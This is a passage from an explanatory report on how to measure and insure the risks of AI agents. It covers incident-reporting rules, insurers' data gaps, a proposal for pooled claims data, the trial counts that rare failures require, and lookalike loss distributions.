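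Reporting practices also differ. One firm applied the criteria differently for much of 2025, which raised the count for its whole sector. About 15% of the year's incidents had no final report by the cut-off date, so the supervisors left them out.

Fewer than 18% of reported major incidents affected other financial firms, and almost a third began with a third party, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Lessons from the European Supervisory Authorities' First DORA Major Incident Report*. The 18% probably overstates how often technology failures in general reach other firms, because an effect on clients or other firms is one of the criteria for a major incident. The figure also covers all technology, not just agents.

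Silent failures may not enter the incident data. DORA defines an incident as an event that both compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. The misread invoice harmed the firm's data but probably did not compromise the security of any system.

Outside finance, the EU's AI Act sets reporting requirements for severe incidents in high-risk uses and for providers of general-purpose models. Trout and colleagues expect that much of this data will be seen only by the authorities. For the United States, they list state data-breach laws and federal disclosure rules for cyber incidents. These would cover an agent that leaked customer records but not one that overpaid a supplier. A federal plan for a centre to share information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure appears to have stalled.

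### Public databases and insurers' records

Universities and non-profit groups compile public databases of AI incidents, mostly from news stories and court cases. These databases show what kinds of failure occur, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't record how many tasks succeeded. They rarely if ever give exact costs, according to Trout and colleagues. They can also be wrong about recovery, as in the PocketOS case.

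Insurers' files should have better data on cost, since an insurer has to settle on an amount before it pays, but agents have no claims history yet. Trout and colleagues cite a March 2026 estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer might record an agent's mistake as an ordinary professional error. Outsiders also learn little from lawsuits that end in private settlements.

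### A proposal for shared data

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed a way to fill these gaps. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, and several co-authors work for other insurers and brokers. They have a commercial interest in a larger AI insurance market, so their growth forecasts deserve more caution than their list of missing data.

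One proposal is for insurers to build a joint database that combines public reports with confidential claims. Each entry would give the type of system, the model, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, with logs where possible. The database would include near misses, which matter for estimating how often checks work. For example, if an approving agent stops 60 misread invoices and misses 40, claims data could include at most the 40 it missed.

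Pooling claims data has precedents. American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that many observers see the project as a major reason. US law already lets insurers pool claims data. The main obstacle is competition, because an insurer with private data hopes to set better prices than its rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that data about agents ages too quickly for this advantage to last.

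They doubt that voluntary sharing will be enough, because a developer has little reason to publicise a near miss that could damage its reputation. There is also evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and also run an anonymous voluntary database, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

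For exposure, they list figures that they say nobody tracks systematically, including the share of agents that rely on the same three model providers, the same cloud companies and the same tools. They also want a map of which agents deal with each other and how much traffic passes between them. This would be the closest equivalent to a table of interbank loans, but it would show traffic instead of possible losses.

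Insurers use the term *accumulation* for losses that hit many policies at once. Shared providers and interactions between agents can both cause it. A court ruling that makes companies newly liable for a type of harm can too, because it would increase claims across many policies even if every agent worked as before. Insurers currently limit accumulation by excluding failures at model providers and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues want modellers to estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. These estimates would help insurers plan, but nobody could check them against a few years of records.

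### Why past losses mislead

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover and expanding it as claims come in. Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too quickly for this to work. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to affect prices. At that rate, tasks would be eight times as long after a year. If the number of steps grew in proportion, the chance of a harmful action in a normal run would rise from 4.7% to 32% under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, even if the failure rate per step stayed the same.

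Past data can also make agents look more dangerous than they are. Trout's company compared public reports of AI incidents with several measures of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew 4.5-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, and an insurer relying on the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as were reported. Trout and colleagues warn that this data is too noisy for strong conclusions.

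Meanwhile, the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022 the typical story was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 companies faced lawsuits over deaths. An insurer relying on old claims could therefore overestimate the number of failures and underestimate the cost of each. These errors might cancel in the average loss, but not in a contagion model, because a single $1 million loss can bankrupt a company that could have absorbed a hundred $10,000 losses over several years.

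Trout and colleagues recommend frequent tests of the system a customer is using now. Such tests would bring work to companies like the lead author's, but old data is a problem no matter who runs the tests. Testing is also limited by the number of trials needed to measure a rare failure.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose an agent processes *n* invoices without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the invoices are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

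(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agent therefore needs about 30,000 invoices without a single error. At 1,000 invoices a month, the manufacturer would need two and a half years. If the provider replaced the model after four months, the 4,000 invoices up to then would show only that the old model's error rate was below 7.5 in 10,000.

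Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is low. To estimate a rate to within 20%, the manufacturer needs to observe about 96 errors. At one misreading per thousand invoices, that means checking about 96,000 invoices.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every error. If the checks catch only 80% of errors, 30,000 invoices with no known error give a limit of 1.25 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose the invoices come in groups of ten with the same layout, and the agent reads either all or none of a group correctly. The 30,000 invoices then count as only 3,000 trials, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000.

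Pooling data helps measure errors that occur separately. A hundred companies that each process 1,000 invoices a month would together reach 30,000 in nine days, provided they used the same version of the model in the same way. Pooling helps much less with common faults, because a year of observing one provider counts as a single trial, however many customers the provider has. The earlier insurance example assumed a 1% annual chance of a common fault. Showing that the chance is no higher than that would take about 300 provider-years without one, or a century of data from three providers. Five years without a common fault at three providers would give an upper limit of 18% on the annual chance.

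Xu and colleagues prove that, when prices are based on logs, the number of runs that guarantees a reliable price grows in proportion to the number of features that describe a run. That number is at most the features per step times the number of steps. An agent with 10 features per step and 20 steps has up to 200 features, while one with 50 features per step and 100 steps has up to 5,000 and could need 25 times as many runs. This supports their view that insurers should cover agents with a narrow, defined job. The proof assumes that the system stays the same across all the runs.

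### Substitutes for a loss record

Planting errors makes it possible to measure how agents respond to them in an afternoon, without waiting for rare failures, as in the injection experiments described earlier. If the manufacturer plants 300 wrong amounts and the approving agent passes 120 of them, the adoption probability is 40%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A company can measure repair in a similar way, by deleting a copy of its database and timing the restoration. Neither test measures how often errors or deletions happen in normal work.

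Trout and colleagues also suggest using *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find the worst it can do, to put an upper limit on severity. A successful attack proves that a loss of a certain size is possible, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that such a loss is impossible, because a real attacker may try something the testers didn't think of.

Experts can sometimes estimate well what nobody has measured. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Those insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors changed slowly. The signs are less encouraging for AI agents. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately,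 but in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and underwriters may choose better customers, so the gap is only a warning that underwriters may be too optimistic. The nuclear estimates differed by a factor of 50, which suggests running a model across the whole range of expert opinion instead of picking one figure.

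Another option is to borrow figures from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with the distribution of losses or delays in a comparable process, such as warehouse picking by robots without AI. The modeller then adds a small chance *ε* of an extreme failure:

new distribution = (1 − *ε*) × borrowed distribution + *ε* × extreme distribution

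The extreme part has a shape parameter *ξ*, and a higher *ξ* makes huge losses more likely. Perrier suggests that experts choose *ε* and *ξ* at first and modellers revise them as data arrive.

The result can depend almost entirely on those choices. Suppose ordinary incidents cost $100 on average and one in a thousand is extreme. With Perrier's suggested type of distribution and a scale of $100,000, an extreme incident costs $200,000 on average if *ξ* is 0.5 and $1 million if it is 0.9. The average cost of all incidents is then about $300 in the first case and $1,100 in the second, although 99.9% of incidents follow the same borrowed distribution in both. A thousand recorded incidents would include about one extreme case, far too few to tell which value of *ξ* is right.

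Perrier's other method starts with the borrowed distribution unchanged, refits it to new data and tests whether it still fits. This works well for common delays but has the same trouble with extreme ones. Perrier demonstrates it on a simulated chain of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery, and so has not yet shown that borrowed figures match real losses from AI.

Figures borrowed from human failures are safer for estimating the cost of a failure than its frequency. A leaked customer record probably costs about the same whether a person or an agent leaked it, but there is no reason to expect the two to leak records equally often. Borrowed figures are also risky for failures that happen together, because agents can share a model and human clerks don't. Perrier joins the separate distributions with functions that set how closely failures at different stages are related, but the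 strength of that relation also has to come from data or judgement.

### The best available measurements

| Quantity | Best available measurement | Unit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to a halt | Share of tasks that need the supplier, from logs, and a timed switch to a backup | Dollars per hour | The value of an hour's work, and suppliers further up the chain |
| Exposure to a wrong output | Limits on each payment and a list of permissions | Dollars or records | No cap on later losses |
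| Rate of halts | Timeouts in logs and public outage records | Halts or hours per month | Outage records don't show how much work stopped |
| Rate of wrong outputs | A sample checked against correct answers | Share of outputs | Tens of thousands of checks for each version if errors are rare |
| Rate of harmful actions | Logs compared with written permissions, plus simulated attacks | Probability per run | The frequency of real attacks, and damage done with permission |
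| Adoption probability | Planted errors | Probability per reading | Results change with the task, the model and the network |
| Common exposure | Supplier registers, and tests of several models on the same cases | Share of work, and joint failure rate | Very few provider-years, and registers that cover only finance |
| Recoverability | Restoration tests and records of returned payments | Probability, with hours to repair | Failures that nobody notices |
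| Loss per incident | Company accounts and insurance claims | Dollars | Few claims, and harm that nobody pays for |
| Expected harm | Incident rate times average net loss per incident | Dollars per task | Too few records from attacks and other bad periods |
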